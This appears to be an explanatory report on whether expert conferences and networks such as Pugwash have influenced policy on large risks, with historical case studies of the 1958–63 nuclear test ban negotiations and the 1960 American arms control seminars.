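# How expert conferences and networks have shaped policy on large risks, and whether they can do so again

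## What an expert convening body is and how its influence can be judged

An expert convening body is an organisation whose main work is bringing selected experts together to discuss a problem. The best-known example is the Pugwash Conferences, which from 1957 gathered scientists from both sides of the Cold War for private talks on nuclear weapons. Historians, former participants and senior politicians have said that such meetings contributed to several arms control treaties. Later organisers have tried the same method on biological risks, artificial intelligence and existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Whether they have good reason to expect results depends on how much the earlier meetings achieved, which is hard to determine.

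An expert convening body brings specialists together, and what it produces is mostly the knowledge and contacts they take home. It usually has no government commission or mass following, and some convening bodies publish almost nothing. By contrast, officials appoint the members of a government advisory committee, set its question and receive its answer. Think tanks employ people to write studies and recommendations, while protest movements rely on large numbers of people to put public pressure on leaders.

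Real groups do not fit neatly into these categories. Löblová's *Shadow expertise* describes how alternative expert groups formed in Britain and the Czech Republic during the Covid-19 pandemic, while governments were consulting advisers they had chosen. Scholars long assumed that an adviser's position inside or outside government affected both the advice and how much weight it carried. How well the various kinds of adviser perform is still a major research question, according to Sustainable Governance Indicators' *Recourse to Scientific Knowledge*.

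### Epistemic communities

The most widely used theory of how expert networks affect what states do comes from the political scientist Peter Haas. *Introduction* (Haas, 1992), the essay that opened an issue of the journal *International Organization*, calls such a network an epistemic community and defines it as "a network of professionals with recognized expertise and competence in a particular domain" and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. *Epistemic communities and experts in health policy-making* (Löblová, 2018) gives the example of specialists who promote health technology assessment, a systematic review of what a treatment does and costs. Many governments use these reviews when deciding whether to pay for a treatment.

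- Values, which give the members a reason to act. The health specialists hold that public budgets should cover only treatments that are effective, or cost-effective.
- Beliefs about causes, which connect possible policies with their results. The specialists believe that decisions based on evidence distribute health care resources better.
- Standards of validity, meaning the members' own criteria for weighing and accepting knowledge. The specialists agree that one can assess a treatment's value and put its benefits and costs into categories or numbers.
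- A common policy enterprise, which is a set of practices aimed at a set of problems. The specialists want governments to adopt the assessments.

Other groups have some of these features but not all of them. Economists share methods but not values, though Haas allows that a school of economists, such as the Keynesians, could qualify. Interest groups share values and aims, but Haas thinks they would keep lobbying if evidence undermined their causal beliefs, whereas members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate. In the debate over whaling, for example, he counts the biologists who studied whales as an epistemic community, but not the managers of the whaling industry or the environmental campaigners.

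That is a demanding test, and researchers seldom apply it. Christensen (2020), in *Expert knowledge and policymaking*, criticises scholars for calling many groups epistemic communities without evidence that they meet Haas's criteria, largely because detailed records of what people believed are rare. He would rather study influence directly and treat experts as one kind of actor among others. This seems right for convening bodies, since a conference is not itself an epistemic community. Haas notes that a national network can become international through conferences, journals, joint research and informal contact, so a conference may help such a community to form. But it may also bring together people who agree on very little. Cross (2013), in *Rethinking Epistemic Communities*, hypothesises that more cohesive communities have more influence. If she is right, organisers who invite adversaries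 are giving up some influence at the start in the hope of building it later.

Haas argues that leaders listen to such people because they face a particular kind of uncertainty. The results of a state's policy may depend on what other states choose, or the policy may have consequences that nobody can fully estimate. Leaders then need an explanation of how a physical or social process works and what would happen if they interfered with it, which they cannot get from raw data or guesses about a rival's intentions. Often they notice this need only in a crisis. During a crisis, leaders also cannot tell who their allies will be or which course will keep them in power, and the routines of their ministries may stop working.

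Influence can then build up in stages. Experts explain what causes what. Leaders use that explanation to work out where their country's interests lie, and sometimes discover interests they did not know they had. The explanation also frames the debate between states, which rules out some options before bargaining begins. The experts then propose specific policies and identify points on which negotiators might agree. If members of the network also take posts in ministries or international secretariats, their ideas can outlast the crisis that first gave them influence.

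Haas acknowledged that leaders may consult experts to win support for a policy they have already chosen, or to have someone to share the blame if it fails. He also conceded that the international distribution of power strongly limits how far states follow any network's preferences, and that earlier studies had found scientists had only a slight and passing influence on American policy. A paper in the same journal issue, on the economists who helped plan the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War, found that expert agreement was possible only in areas removed from political conflict, and nuclear weapons are among the most politically contested subjects.

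### Track II diplomacy

Many of the bodies relevant to this report practised Track II diplomacy, meaning unofficial policy talks between people from rival states. Talks that officials also attend are usually called Track 1.5. Participants normally take part in a personal capacity, speaking for themselves and not for a government or employer. This lets a physicist admit that the other side has a point without committing anyone to a concession, but a government can still choose which physicists may travel.

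Supporters offer two accounts of how such talks reduce danger. One is that they generate new policy ideas. Participants understand what worries their own governments, but they can discuss options that an official could not raise without appearing to offer them. These ideas affect policy only if participants take them home and officials act on them, and enthusiasts tend to give both steps little attention. The ideas need not be original, since a meeting may simply introduce one country to an argument already familiar in another.

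The other account is that meetings build trust. People who meet repeatedly can exchange information about intentions and military capabilities, which makes misunderstanding less likely, and each side may become more confident that the other would keep an agreement. However, two scientists may come to trust each other completely while their defence ministries remain suspicious. The scientists' trust can still matter indirectly, because a scientist is more likely to be persuaded by a foreign colleague they believe is sincere.

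The managers of Longview's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, a philanthropic fund that supports such dialogues, claim the dialogues have "strong track records" in reaching decision-makers. Reaching decision-makers is much less than changing their decisions, and the claim is not independent because the managers are describing their own fund's grants.

### Measuring influence

James Voorhees's history of the Dartmouth Conference, another series of unofficial Soviet-American talks, distinguishes direct influence on a state's policy from indirect influence on the climate of opinion in which leaders make policy. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, apply the distinction to Pugwash and conclude that it arguably had indirect influence and may have had direct influence too. They are more confident about indirect influence because claims about it are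 harder to refute. A document can refute the claim that a conference changed a particular decision on a particular date, but it is hard to say what evidence would count against an effect spread over many decisions and many years. Open Philanthropy's *Track Record of Policy-Oriented Philanthropy* found the same problem with donors' success stories in general, many of which involve diffuse effects over ten years or more.

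For either kind, the quantity of interest is counterfactual influence, the difference the body made compared with what would have happened without it:

influence = P(outcome with the body) − P(outcome without the body)

The second term refers to the same historical situation without the body, with everyone else free to respond, including anyone who might have organised a similar meeting. Other occasions when nobody met are not a substitute, because they differ in too many ways. Above all, improving relations between two governments make both meetings and treaties more likely.

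Suppose two leaders were already 60% likely to sign a treaty, and a series of meetings raised the figure to 80%. The meetings' influence is the difference, 0.2. If the leaders do sign, and if the meetings could only have helped, the chance that the treaty would have failed without them is 0.2 divided by 0.8, or one in four. The meetings made the treaty more likely, but the leaders would probably have signed it anyway.

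The 0.2 can be the product of the probabilities of several steps. For example, there might be an 80% chance that the meetings changed the mind of a scientist who would otherwise have kept his old opinion, a 50% chance that he then got his argument to a leader, and a 50% chance that the leader would have chosen differently without it, which multiply to 0.2. The evidence is usually best for the scientist's change of mind, because foreign colleagues saw it happen, and worst for the leader's choice, so the total can be very uncertain even when the meetings are well documented.

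These ways of judging influence don't measure whether the policy was good, so an influential body with a mistaken theory would score highly. Haas set out to explain influence and expressly left aside whether the experts were correct. Open Philanthropy likewise counts a change in policy as a success whatever its social effect.

### Where the evidence misleads

Much of the testimony comes from interested parties, and several of the standard accounts of Pugwash are by or about people who were in it or close to it. These people knew what was said in the meetings, but few of them saw what happened in the cabinet room, and they had given years of their lives to Pugwash. Official papers could help check their accounts, but Kraft and colleagues point out that many of the relevant nuclear records remain classified. *Pugwash literature review* (Rubinson, 2019) identifies two more obstacles, the private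 nature of the conferences and the organisation's complicated structure. The lack of a record of a scientist advising a leader is therefore only weak evidence that no such conversation took place, though it is no evidence that one did.

Another kind of evidence for influence is gratitude from policymakers. *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, a funder's note on the Pugwash case, finds a fairly strong claim to influence. It relies on negotiators who credited the conferences and on Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, who told one of the founders that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views. The note acknowledges that it did not review a detailed case. Such thanks are easy to give, and a leader may be most grateful to the experts who supplied respectable reasons for what he already wanted. *Pugwash in the 21st Century* (Christiansen and Simonen, 2025), by contrast,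 describes the organisation's "modest impact on world politics" and remarks that its reputation is large by comparison.

Experts can still matter when a leader already leans their way. Christensen warns against confusing the motive for consulting an expert with the effect of doing so, since someone appointed for show may end up with real power over policy. But the leader's prior inclination limits how much difference an expert can make. If a leader was 90% likely to act anyway, an adviser can have raised that probability by at most 10 percentage points. This complicates the popular advice that experts should wait for a window of opportunity, a period in which leaders already have other reasons to want the policy. Experts are easier to hear in such a period, but they also have less to change. They probably have the most room to influence leaders who are wavering.

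The most serious problem is the choice of cases. If fifty series of unofficial talks had no effect, and governments reached agreement on one in ten of the subjects anyway, about five of the series would still precede an agreement. Historians would write mostly about these five, each of which would have proud participants, a plausible chain of contacts and perhaps a grateful minister. A study of only these five would find that agreement followed the talks every time.

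Haas's remedy was to compare countries where a network was active with countries where it was not, and the years of its activity with the years before and after. He also asked researchers to identify credible alternatives that the network had ruled out, and to test other explanations for what leaders did. Löblová compared health assessment specialists in Poland and the Czech Republic. The Polish specialists ran workshops for officials, gained positions of influence in the health ministry and convinced the minister that their method would solve urgent problems, including compliance with a European directive. The Czech specialists pursued the same goal, but their country did not institutionalise the method. Effort and expertise alone therefore cannot explain the Polish result, and one plausible explanation is that the Polish minister had a problem that needed solving. The comparison is more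 informative than another account of the Polish success would be, but it is imperfect because the Polish group formed around 2002 and the Czech one only around 2011.

Nuclear diplomacy offers few such pairs, but there are still reasonable arguments for studying famous successes. A single case, even an unusual one, can provide evidence of how influence works. For example, letters and minutes might show that a scientist changed his mind after a particular meeting and then took the new argument to someone with power. Rare successes may also account for most of the value of such talks. If one series of talks in fifty is worth a thousand units and the rest are worth one each, the average is about 21, and nearly all of it comes from the single success. A donor deciding whether to fund such talks should therefore study that success closely.

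This argument has two limits. Studying the success can show how large a success might be, but not whether one happens in every fifty attempts or every five thousand, and the average value of an attempt depends just as heavily on that rate. The argument also depends heavily on what would have happened otherwise in a single case. If that treaty would have been signed anyway, most of the value disappears.

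The same questions apply to every convening body, whether famous or forgotten. Who attended, and did they have both the knowledge to persuade and the standing to be heard at home? Under what rules did they meet, and could they in practice speak for themselves? Who paid, and how did the funding affect the choice of guests or subjects? Who listened? States differ greatly in who can reach their leaders and in whether decisions are carried out. Finally, what would have happened if the experts had never been brought together?

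## The nuclear test ban, 1958 to 1963: official and private meetings of experts

In the late 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began to negotiate a treaty to end all nuclear weapons tests. The hardest technical problem was detecting secret underground tests. Official delegations worked on this problem at the Geneva Conference of Experts in the summer of 1958, and scientists attending in a personal capacity also discussed it at the private Pugwash conferences. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground.

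The demand for a ban grew out of fear of radioactive fallout. In 1954 a 15-megaton American test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making others seriously ill. By the mid-1950s both superpowers saw a need to discuss a ban. The Soviet government wanted countries to stop testing before setting up a control system, but the American government wanted the controls first because it feared that a closed society could test in secret (Richards and Zavales 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*).

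President Eisenhower proposed that technical experts meet to study how to monitor a ban. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev at first refused, arguing that a ban was a political matter, not a scientific one. Eisenhower replied that such studies were "necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". Soviet officials took this to mean that a treaty would follow once the experts had met, while the Americans meant that the experts would find out whether a treaty was feasible.

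The two governments chose their delegations accordingly. A senior Soviet diplomat sat with the Soviet scientists, while the State Department sent three fairly junior observers. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth 1998) describes the American delegates as an opponent of a test ban, a moderate supporter and a neutral chairman, and reports that the secretary of state expected them to need no political guidance.

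### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

The experts had little trouble with most kinds of test. An explosion in the air gives off sound, radio waves and radioactive debris, and sound from an underwater explosion travels far through the ocean. A deep underground explosion may release no debris at all, so distant observers have only its seismic waves, the vibrations that travel through the earth. Earthquakes produce these too. Observers must therefore identify an event as well as detect it, and identification is much harder. The existing American network could detect almost any underground explosion of 10 kilotons or more but could not identify it as nuclear, as Lay reported in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons.)

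In 1958 the experts accepted only one method of telling explosions from earthquakes, known as "first motion". An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the first wave to arrive should lift the ground at every distant station. In an earthquake, masses of rock slip past each other, and the ground should rise first at some stations and sink first at others. A clear downward first movement at even one station would therefore rule out an explosion, but upward movements at two or three stations would prove little, since an earthquake can also cause those. The method needs many stations on different sides of the event and a first wave strong enough to stand out from the background noise.

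The experts therefore argued about how many control posts were needed. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. Two young American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 to identify 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more, if five stations had to record the first motion of each event. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismographs, and ten ships. He expected this network to identify 90% of events equivalent to five kilotons or more.

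That left between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year that nobody could tell from a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to search 40 to 80 square miles at the site of each one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* They could collect samples and test them for radioactive debris, as the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* explains.

On 21 August 1958 both sides recommended a system based on Penney's plan, but they did not agree on who would order an inspection. The Western experts wanted every unidentified event to lead to one, whereas the Soviet experts wanted a control commission, in which every member had a veto, to decide each case.

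### How the agreement came apart

The experts had based their estimates on a single underground nuclear explosion, an American test of 1.7 kilotons called Rainier. Formal negotiations opened on 31 October 1958, just as the United States was completing Hardtack II, a series that included several more underground tests. In January 1959 the chief American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that the new recordings implied there might be ten to fifteen times as many earthquakes equivalent to a given explosion as the experts had thought. He also said the Geneva network would identify 90% of events only above about 20 kilotons, not five. James Fisk, who had led the American experts in Geneva, told officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than the Rainier data, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. Carl Romney,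 a US Air Force seismologist, soon raised the estimate of unidentifiable earthquakes from 20–100 a year to 700–3,000.

Then Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described a way to cheat. If a country exploded a bomb in a large enough underground cavity, the surrounding rock would spring back instead of deforming permanently, so the seismic waves travelling outwards would be much weaker. Latter calculated that this "decoupling" could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, so a 300-kiloton explosion might look like a one-kiloton explosion. An American government panel under Lloyd Berkner thought a factor of ten was more likely. Decoupling would also have been difficult to carry out. By 1965 the United States had spent over $3.2 million on a project to test it with an explosion of only 0.1 kilotons, and had not begun to build the cavity.

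Official experts met again in November and December 1959. This time they studied the same recordings and reached different answers. The dispute turned on the relation between an explosion's yield in kilotons, *Y*, and its seismic magnitude, *M*:

- American scientists: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet scientists: M = 4.2 + (2/3) log Y

For a one-kiloton explosion, log Y is zero, so the two formulas give magnitudes of 3.65 and 4.2. Weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones, so a difference of half a unit greatly changes the monitoring problem. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion, and the Soviet scientists' final estimate was 3,000. The 1958 experts had estimated 10,000.

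The delegations disagreed partly about which measurements to trust. The Soviet scientists left out stations in a "shadow zone", roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres from the explosion, where the earth's structure weakens the waves. Including those stations lowered the average magnitude. Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a ban was desirable. Hans Bethe, who wanted a ban, presented the decoupling theory with Latter, who did not. Barth found no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved what they said. In his view, the evidence was uncertain enough for both delegations to defend their readings in good faith.

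The Soviet scientists turned out to be closer to the truth. Richards and Zavales report that by the early 1970s there were almost no earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China that seismologists could mistake for a five-kiloton explosion. Romney had estimated 100 to 500 a year. But the Soviet scientists had lacked good grounds for their confidence, because first motion, the direction in which the ground first moves, is often hidden by noise and proved very unreliable. The method that worked compares waves that pass through the deep earth with waves that spread along its surface, since explosions produce much weaker surface waves than earthquakes do. Seismologists developed it too late to affect the negotiations.

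Distrust also made the Americans slower to learn. In March 1960 Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia and reported seismic waves as strong as those from a five-kiloton nuclear explosion under the conditions of the Rainier test. The report was an early hint that signals from Soviet territory might be stronger than the Americans assumed, which would make secret tests easier to detect. Latter would not accept it because it lacked confirming details. A private meeting between scientists who trusted each other might have helped.

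### The black boxes

Pugwash held two conferences in England in 1962, a small one in Cambridge in August and a large one in London in September. The physicist Freeman Dyson attended both, and in *Pugwash 1962* (Dyson 1962) he called the London meeting a total failure as a way for Soviet and Western scientists to get to know each other. At that meeting, however, three American and three Soviet scientists suggested monitoring a test ban with sealed automatic seismic stations, soon nicknamed "black boxes".

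The suggestion to use sealed, automatic stations addressed objections from both sides. In 1958 Western experts had pointed out that a country running its own stations could switch a few wires and make an explosion look like an earthquake. Sealing the stations would make this harder. Automatic stations would also need no resident foreign staff, which mattered to the Soviet government because it regarded inspection as a cover for espionage.

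The Berkner panel had made a similar proposal in January 1959, when it considered how to improve the Geneva system without adding manned posts. It recommended unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake regions and estimated that they could identify 98% of one-kiloton events, according to the US State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*. Pugwash added the support of three Soviet scientists, who could argue for the idea at home.

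Participants have described how ideas could spread beyond these meetings. Dyson recalled that the Soviet scientists at Cambridge insisted on agreed written statements, which they promised to circulate at a high level in their government. In London, the American strategist Donald Brennan explained to the Soviet physicist Lev Artsimovich how remote locks could prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Artsimovich put a sketch of the idea in his pocket, and Brennan wrote in *Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs* (1963) that he was sure Artsimovich would take the idea home.

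After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Soviet government indicated that it would consider the black boxes, and in November its negotiators formally proposed them in Geneva. Several weeks later they suggested three sites on Soviet territory and agreed that international personnel could help install the equipment. Richards and Zavales say that the offer was based on the six scientists' suggestion, but they don't say who took it to the leadership. The Soviet government may have approved of the idea before its scientists put their names to it. Dyson had noticed that his Soviet colleagues quickly became hard bargainers once they felt they were speaking for their country.

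The Soviet negotiators offered the boxes as a replacement for manned stations and on-site inspections, while the Western governments saw them as an addition. A British minister told Parliament in December 1962 that automatic stations could help with detection and, to some degree, identification, but that some inspections would still be necessary (Hansard, 1962).

The bargaining then turned to the number of inspections. In 1961 the United States asked for 20 a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union offered three. By the winter of 1962–63 President Kennedy wanted eight to ten, and Khrushchev would accept two or three. In January 1963 Soviet diplomats handed over a list of 73 Soviet seismic stations and the Americans suggested sites for automatic ones, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*. The Harvard Crimson's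 *Towards a Test Ban* reported that the American demand eventually fell to seven, but the Soviet limit stayed at three.

It is unclear how much the black boxes helped to narrow the gap from 17 inspections to four. American researchers had found that there were fewer Soviet earthquakes than they had thought, and the United States had told the other negotiators before the London conference that it would ask for fewer inspections. However, the Federation of American Scientists noted press reports that the United States might ask for even fewer if the other checks were foolproof.

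Seismology could not close the remaining gap, because seismologists had no special knowledge of what risk of exposure would deter a particular government. The risk of exposure rose with the number of inspections. In 1962 American researchers expected 10 to 15 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union above magnitude 4.75. Suppose there were 15, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test when they visited one. Three inspections would have a 20% chance (3/15) of finding it, and seven would have a 47% chance (7/15). If three of the 15 events were tests, three inspections would have about a 52% chance of finding at least one, and seven would have about an 88% chance.

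The Soviet leaders also had a military reason to keep the number low, which a better seismograph would not have removed. The biologist Matthew Meselson told a Harvard audience that they saw secrecy as making up for the American lead in nuclear missiles (Bevard, 1962, *Faculty Group Speaks on Consequences of*).

### Why the treaty allowed underground tests

A partial ban made the dispute unnecessary, because each side believed that it could detect tests in the air and under water well enough with its own equipment, without entering the other's territory. Eisenhower had proposed a ban limited to tests in the atmosphere and the ocean in April 1959, and Khrushchev had rejected it. On 27 August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed a draft treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground. The Soviet Union rejected that too, because it would have allowed underground testing to continue.

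The Senate had to approve any treaty by a two-thirds majority, and by March 1963 it seemed unlikely to approve a comprehensive ban even if the two governments agreed on how many inspections to allow. On 2 July Khrushchev announced that he would accept a partial ban, and for the first time he did not also demand a halt to underground tests. Negotiations opened in Moscow on 15 July. The Americans made a last attempt at a comprehensive ban and tried to arrange meetings between their seismologist, Frank Press, and Soviet colleagues, but their hosts said that all the Soviet seismologists were away or unavailable.

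Ten days later the negotiators had a treaty almost identical to the Western draft of 1962. It has no provision for control posts, black boxes or inspections. American military leaders supported it on condition that the United States kept up an extensive programme of underground tests. Over the next three decades six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

### What caused the treaty

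The best evidence for Pugwash's influence is the testimony of negotiators who credited the conferences, cited in Rubinson's 2019 review of the historical literature. The historians he covers associate Pugwash with the test ban treaty in particular, according to the summary in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*. Negotiators are better witnesses than Pugwash members, but the summary does not include their names or the decision they thought Pugwash had changed. Historians also cannot easily check such claims against Pugwash's own papers, because the organisation has no institutional archive.

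Pugwash's own claims are weaker evidence. In its newsletter, Pugwash (1964) pointed to a close correspondence between ideas at its conferences and at the official disarmament talks, but influence could have run in either direction. Dyson reported that the Cambridge working group closest to the official agenda "degenerated into a dogged defense of official positions".

One of the three main rival explanations is the Cuban missile crisis. Barth credits the crisis with renewing the effort at arms control, and *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Negotiations* also dates the negotiators' success to the period after it. The crisis helps explain why both leaders wanted an agreement in 1963, but it doesn't explain the terms, because the two sides were still deadlocked over inspections three months after the crisis.

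Fear of fallout explains the treaty's terms much better. *The Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Békés, 2018) treats the agreement as the solution to a global pollution crisis, and it did ban the tests that spread fallout while allowing those that did not. Radioactivity had risen significantly worldwide by the spring of 1962, and some scientists warned about iodine-131 in milk. But people had feared fallout since 1954, so fear alone does not explain the treaty's timing.

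The third explanation is the leaders' own aims. Eisenhower, Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, all apparently favoured a comprehensive ban, and an emotional appeal from Macmillan helped to restart talks in 1962. The superpowers also had less to give up by accepting a partial ban. American strategy was moving away from very large warheads, which reduced the need to test in the atmosphere, and both countries had just completed large series of tests.

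Together these explanations account for most of what happened without any help from Pugwash. The treaty's text is especially hard to credit to Pugwash, because the Western governments had put forward their draft a week before the London conference opened. Pugwash may still have helped indirectly, by keeping Soviet and American scientists in contact when official talks were failing. Its clearest direct effect was on the Soviet position in the negotiations for a comprehensive ban, but those negotiations failed. Pugwash probably made little difference to the treaty that the leaders signed.

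### Technical agreement without political agreement

The Geneva experts could estimate how many secret tests a network would miss, but they had no authority to decide how many their governments should tolerate, which Richards and Zavales call "ultimately a political question". Because the governments had not settled that question first, each new measurement became an argument for or against a treaty. The private meetings gave scientists more freedom to propose a compromise, but governments had the same disagreement over the black boxes as soon as they took up the idea.

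Scientists continued to hope that better detection would lead to a comprehensive ban. At Dubrovnik in September 1963, Pugwash (1963) recommended a joint seismological programme to help extend the treaty to underground tests, and distributed the proceedings to heads of state. Because the early negotiations had failed, the US Defense Department had increased government funding for seismology more than thirtyfold, and by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. However, governments did not agree on the text of a comprehensive treaty until 1996.

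## The American arms control seminars and the 1960 Summer Study

While diplomats argued about how to verify a test ban, a group of academics around Boston asked what agreements with the Soviet Union were supposed to achieve. They concluded that a good agreement might not reduce weapons at all, because two enemies who meant to keep nuclear weapons could still cooperate to make war less likely. They called this "arms control", to distinguish it from disarmament. In 1960 they developed the idea at a conference and a summer study, and in a special issue of the journal *Daedalus*. Within a year several people from these meetings held posts in President Kennedy's administration.

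### The seminars and the people in them

Many of the physicists had begun advising the government during the Second World War, at the MIT Radiation Laboratory or on the Manhattan Project. The armed forces kept consulting them after the war, often at "summer studies", where scientists spent a few weeks on a secret military problem. In the early 1950s twenty or more MIT physicists worked on a project that judged a defence against Soviet bombers feasible, as Adler (1992) recounts in *The emergence of cooperation*. Some advisers later lost confidence in defence. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer, was staff director of the Gaither study, a secret government review of 1957. He recalled being convinced by its conclusions that nobody could really protect the American people in a global nuclear war.

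Other members were specialists in deterrence, the use of threats to prevent an attack. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician at RAND, had studied how easily a surprise attack could destroy American bombers and missiles. Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist, used ideas from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The group also included lawyers and political scientists, among them Robert Bowie and Henry Kissinger, who ran Harvard's Center for International Affairs.

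From about 1958, people with these interests met in seminars and discussion groups in the Boston area. The groups included committed advocates of disarmament. *Insiders and outsiders* (Wilson 2014) traces arms control to the mixing of these advocates with deterrence theorists. The groups had little to read on arms control. When Gerald Holton, editor of *Daedalus*, proposed a special issue on the subject, seminar members helped him produce it.

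Holton's guest editor was Donald Brennan, the mathematician who later explained remote locks to Lev Artsimovich at Pugwash. On 20 and 21 May 1960 most of the authors discussed their drafts with about forty other specialists at a closed conference at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which published the journal. The guests included Wohlstetter, the sociologist David Riesman and the former State Department official Paul Nitze. Several authors then substantially rewrote their papers. The Johnson Foundation of Racine, Wisconsin, paid for the project, according to Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960).

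Unlike Pugwash, the project had no Soviet participants. Holton chose authors to represent American points of view, because no treaty could succeed unless American policy advisers and the Senate accepted it. Nearly all the authors had worked closely with the military or political side of the government. Some clearly had access to secrets. Wiesner sat on the President's Science Advisory Committee, and Brennan worked at Lincoln Laboratory, an MIT centre for military research. But Wiesner reported that even the classified literature contained little about arms control, and he did not think secrecy explained the shortage of published work.

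The Academy also held a Summer Study on arms control in 1960. Its results included *Strategy and Arms Control*, by Schelling and the young political scientist Morton Halperin, and the Twentieth Century Fund's *Arms reduction* (1961). The Fund, an American foundation, published both books, but this does not show that it paid for the study.

The *Daedalus* issue reached far more people than its authors could have met. An enlarged edition appeared in early 1961, sold all 20,000 copies and went into a second printing, which Adler calls unprecedented for such a specialised work. Kennedy called the issue the "Bible" on arms control, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Arms Control, Disarmament and National Security*. The Academy has an interest in repeating this compliment, and doesn't say which of Kennedy's opinions the issue changed.

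### What arms control meant

Earlier advocates had usually defended limited agreements as steps towards total disarmament. Schelling thought each measure should be judged on its own merits. His *Daedalus* essay started from official proposals for "measures to safeguard against surprise attack". Such measures protected each side's ability to retaliate, so they preserved nuclear forces and could even cost more than an unrestrained policy. He argued for judging a measure by whether it made war less likely, whether it would limit the violence of a war, and whether it saved both sides from spending money on weapons that cancelled each other out.

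The argument did not require the two governments to trust each other or sign a treaty. Schelling pointed out that ancient despots who hated each other had exchanged hostages and drunk wine from the same glass. When he wrote, the nuclear powers had stopped testing without signing anything, and he considered this real arms control because each side probably held back only as long as the other did. But the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

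The aim of this work was strategic stability, in which neither side gains by striking first or by building more weapons. Suppose countries A and B each have 100 single-warhead missiles, and A considers firing all of its missiles at B's. If B's missiles stand in the open, perhaps five would survive to hit A in return. If B keeps them in concrete silos and submarines, perhaps 60 would.

Now suppose there is a crisis, and A's leader thinks there is a probability *p* that B is about to fire everything it has. He wants as few warheads as possible to land on his country. If he waits, he should expect 100*p* warheads. If he strikes first, he should expect either five or 60. Striking first therefore looks better to him when

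*p* > (warheads that land if A strikes first) / (warheads that land if B does)

A's leader has reason to strike first if he thinks an attack by B is more than 5% likely when missiles are in the open, or more than 60% likely when they are protected. B's leader can make the same calculation, and each knows that the other may be making it, so when missiles are in the open, fear of an attack could itself cause one.

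Missile defence changes the result. Suppose A builds interceptors that can destroy 50 incoming warheads. If B attacks first with all 100 of its missiles, 50 warheads still land. But if A strikes first, B has only 60 missiles left and lands ten warheads. A's leader should now prefer to strike if he thinks an attack is more than 20% likely (10/50), even if he built the interceptors purely for protection.

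The interceptors also give B a reason to build more missiles. If B believes it must be able to land 20 warheads in retaliation to deter A, it now needs 70 surviving missiles. At a survival rate of 60%, it must start with about 117. If A adds 50 more interceptors, B needs 200.

| Situation | B's missiles | Missiles left after A strikes | Warheads B can then land | A prefers to strike if *p* exceeds |
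|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles in the open | 100 | 5 | 5 | 5% |
| Missiles in silos and submarines | 100 | 60 | 60 | 60% |
| The same, but A has 50 interceptors | 100 | 60 | 10 | 20% |
| B responds by building more | 117 | 70 | 20 | 30% |
| No interceptors, and both sides cut to 20 missiles | 20 | 12 | 12 | 60% |

The last row shows why arms controllers distrusted simple reductions. The cut gives A's leader no more reason to strike out of fear than before. But B can no longer land the 20 warheads it thinks it needs to deter A. The cut is dangerous if B is right, but safe if ten would be enough. Nobody could measure how many warheads were needed, just as no seismologist could say what risk of exposure would deter a government from cheating on a test ban.

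Under the theory, weapons that could destroy cities but not missiles were good for stability, because they gave neither side a reason to strike first. Interceptors around cities were harmful, while those around missile sites could help by allowing more missiles to survive. Most senior American officers found the theory "quite odd", according to the historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Adler quotes. It seemed to imply that the United States should not aim at Soviet missiles and should perhaps leave its own cities undefended.

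Schelling also recognised that the advice could quickly go out of date. A satellite that warned of an attack one year might help an attacker choose targets the next. Negotiators could spend years on a treaty and then find that new evidence had undermined the reason for it.

### Adler's explanation of the influence

Emanuel Adler, a political scientist, published his study of the group in the same 1992 journal issue in which Haas defined epistemic communities. He begins from the fact that nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons. Leaders could not learn from experience how such a war might start, so their expectations depended on theories and models, which the experts supplied. In his account the ideas then passed through a kind of evolution:

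- Innovation: American experts developed the theory of arms control among themselves.
- Selection: the American government chose some of their ideas as the basis for negotiations with the Soviet Union.
- Diffusion: the ideas spread to other officials at home and to Soviet scientists and leaders.
- Retention: institutions and agreements, above all the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, kept the ideas in use after the original debate had ended.

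Adler's emphasis on a national group gives convening bodies a reason to consider national meetings as well as international ones. On his account, Americans developed the main ideas among themselves, and meetings with Soviet scientists mattered mostly for spreading them. Americans at a closed meeting in Boston could discuss weaknesses in their own forces more freely than they could at Pugwash. They could also agree on a position before meeting anyone who might reject it.

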